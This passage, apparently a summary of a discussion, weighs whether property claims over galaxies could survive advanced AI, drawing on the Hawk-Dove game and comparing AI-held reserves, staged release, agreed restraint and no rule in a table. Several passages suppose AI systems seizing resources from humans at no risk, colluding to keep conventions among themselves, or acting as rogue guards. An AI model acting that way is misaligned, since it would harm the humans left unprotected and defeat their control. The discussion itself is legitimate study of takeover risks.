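Another commenter suggested that a small group in control of an aligned AI might divide up what the AI could produce, perhaps by giving each member a slice of space. That would be a kind of property, even if today's laws had disappeared. Lermen thought that this was possible but unlikely, and that it gave no reason to expect shares in AI companies to become claims to galaxies. The same problem applies to the tradable claims in the AI Futures Project's plan, which would have value only if the group in control chose to recognise them.

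A different defence of property comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game, which shows how respect for possession can persist without courts or police. Two animals meet over something worth 10 points. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the 10 points or losing 30 through injury. If every animal fights when it arrived first and otherwise gives way, none get hurt and each gets 5 points on average. An animal that always fought would get 10 when it arrived first but lose 10 on average when it didn't, averaging zero overall.

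The result depends on a fight being risky for both sides. An AI that could beat humans at no risk would get the full 10 by attacking. The commenter who raised the game thought other AIs might punish it, because an attack would weaken the convention they all relied on. But the AIs could easily limit the convention to themselves, as Lermen suggests, which would leave humans unprotected.

Several commenters questioned whether anyone should own a galaxy outright. An owner who could keep everyone out could run torture simulations there, so others might accept the claim more readily if the owner allowed limited audits. One participant objected that whoever controlled the audits could use them as a weapon, and that a panel of auditors might collude. The person who had suggested audits replied that both sides could help design an AI auditor whose goal was to stay neutral. Like a reserve, this would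 require a lot of trust in an AI.

None of these arrangements would survive an AI that wanted the galaxies for itself. If the AI follows its instructions, a reserve needs only a sound mandate. Staged release also needs each generation to honour the shares that earlier generations handed out. Leaving resources unclaimed by agreement creates no shares for a later power to cancel, but the agreement could collapse if one side's AI became far stronger than the others'.

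### The arrangements compared

These arrangements can be combined. People could agree to a period of restraint, then follow it with a reserve or a staged release. Going from a reserve or a staged release back to restraint is much harder, because nobody can reliably recall probes that are already on their way. The table compares the arrangements separately and adds the case in which nobody makes any rule.

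| Arrangement | What is lost while waiting | Who holds power meanwhile | If someone defects | How people correct errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-held reserve | Starlight and short-lived stars, unless the guard intervenes | The guards and whoever can give them orders | Guards can resist outsiders, but nobody may be able to stop a rogue guard | By sending new orders, while these can still arrive and the guards obey |
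| Staged release | The same losses in the unreleased part, plus distant galaxies if they come last and no guard is there yet | Early owners, and whoever guards the rest | Guards can stop seizures, but early owners may manipulate later rounds | By changing the rules between rounds; earlier releases are hard to undo |
| Agreed restraint | Starlight, and about one galaxy in 5 billion each year | Existing governments and their inspectors | Rivals can impose penalties if they find out early; otherwise a race begins | By renegotiating, as long as nobody has launched |
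| No rule | Little, since nobody has to wait, though a race may burn resources | Whoever builds and launches fastest | There is no agreement to break, and rivals race or fight | Through trade or persuasion between owners, or not at all |
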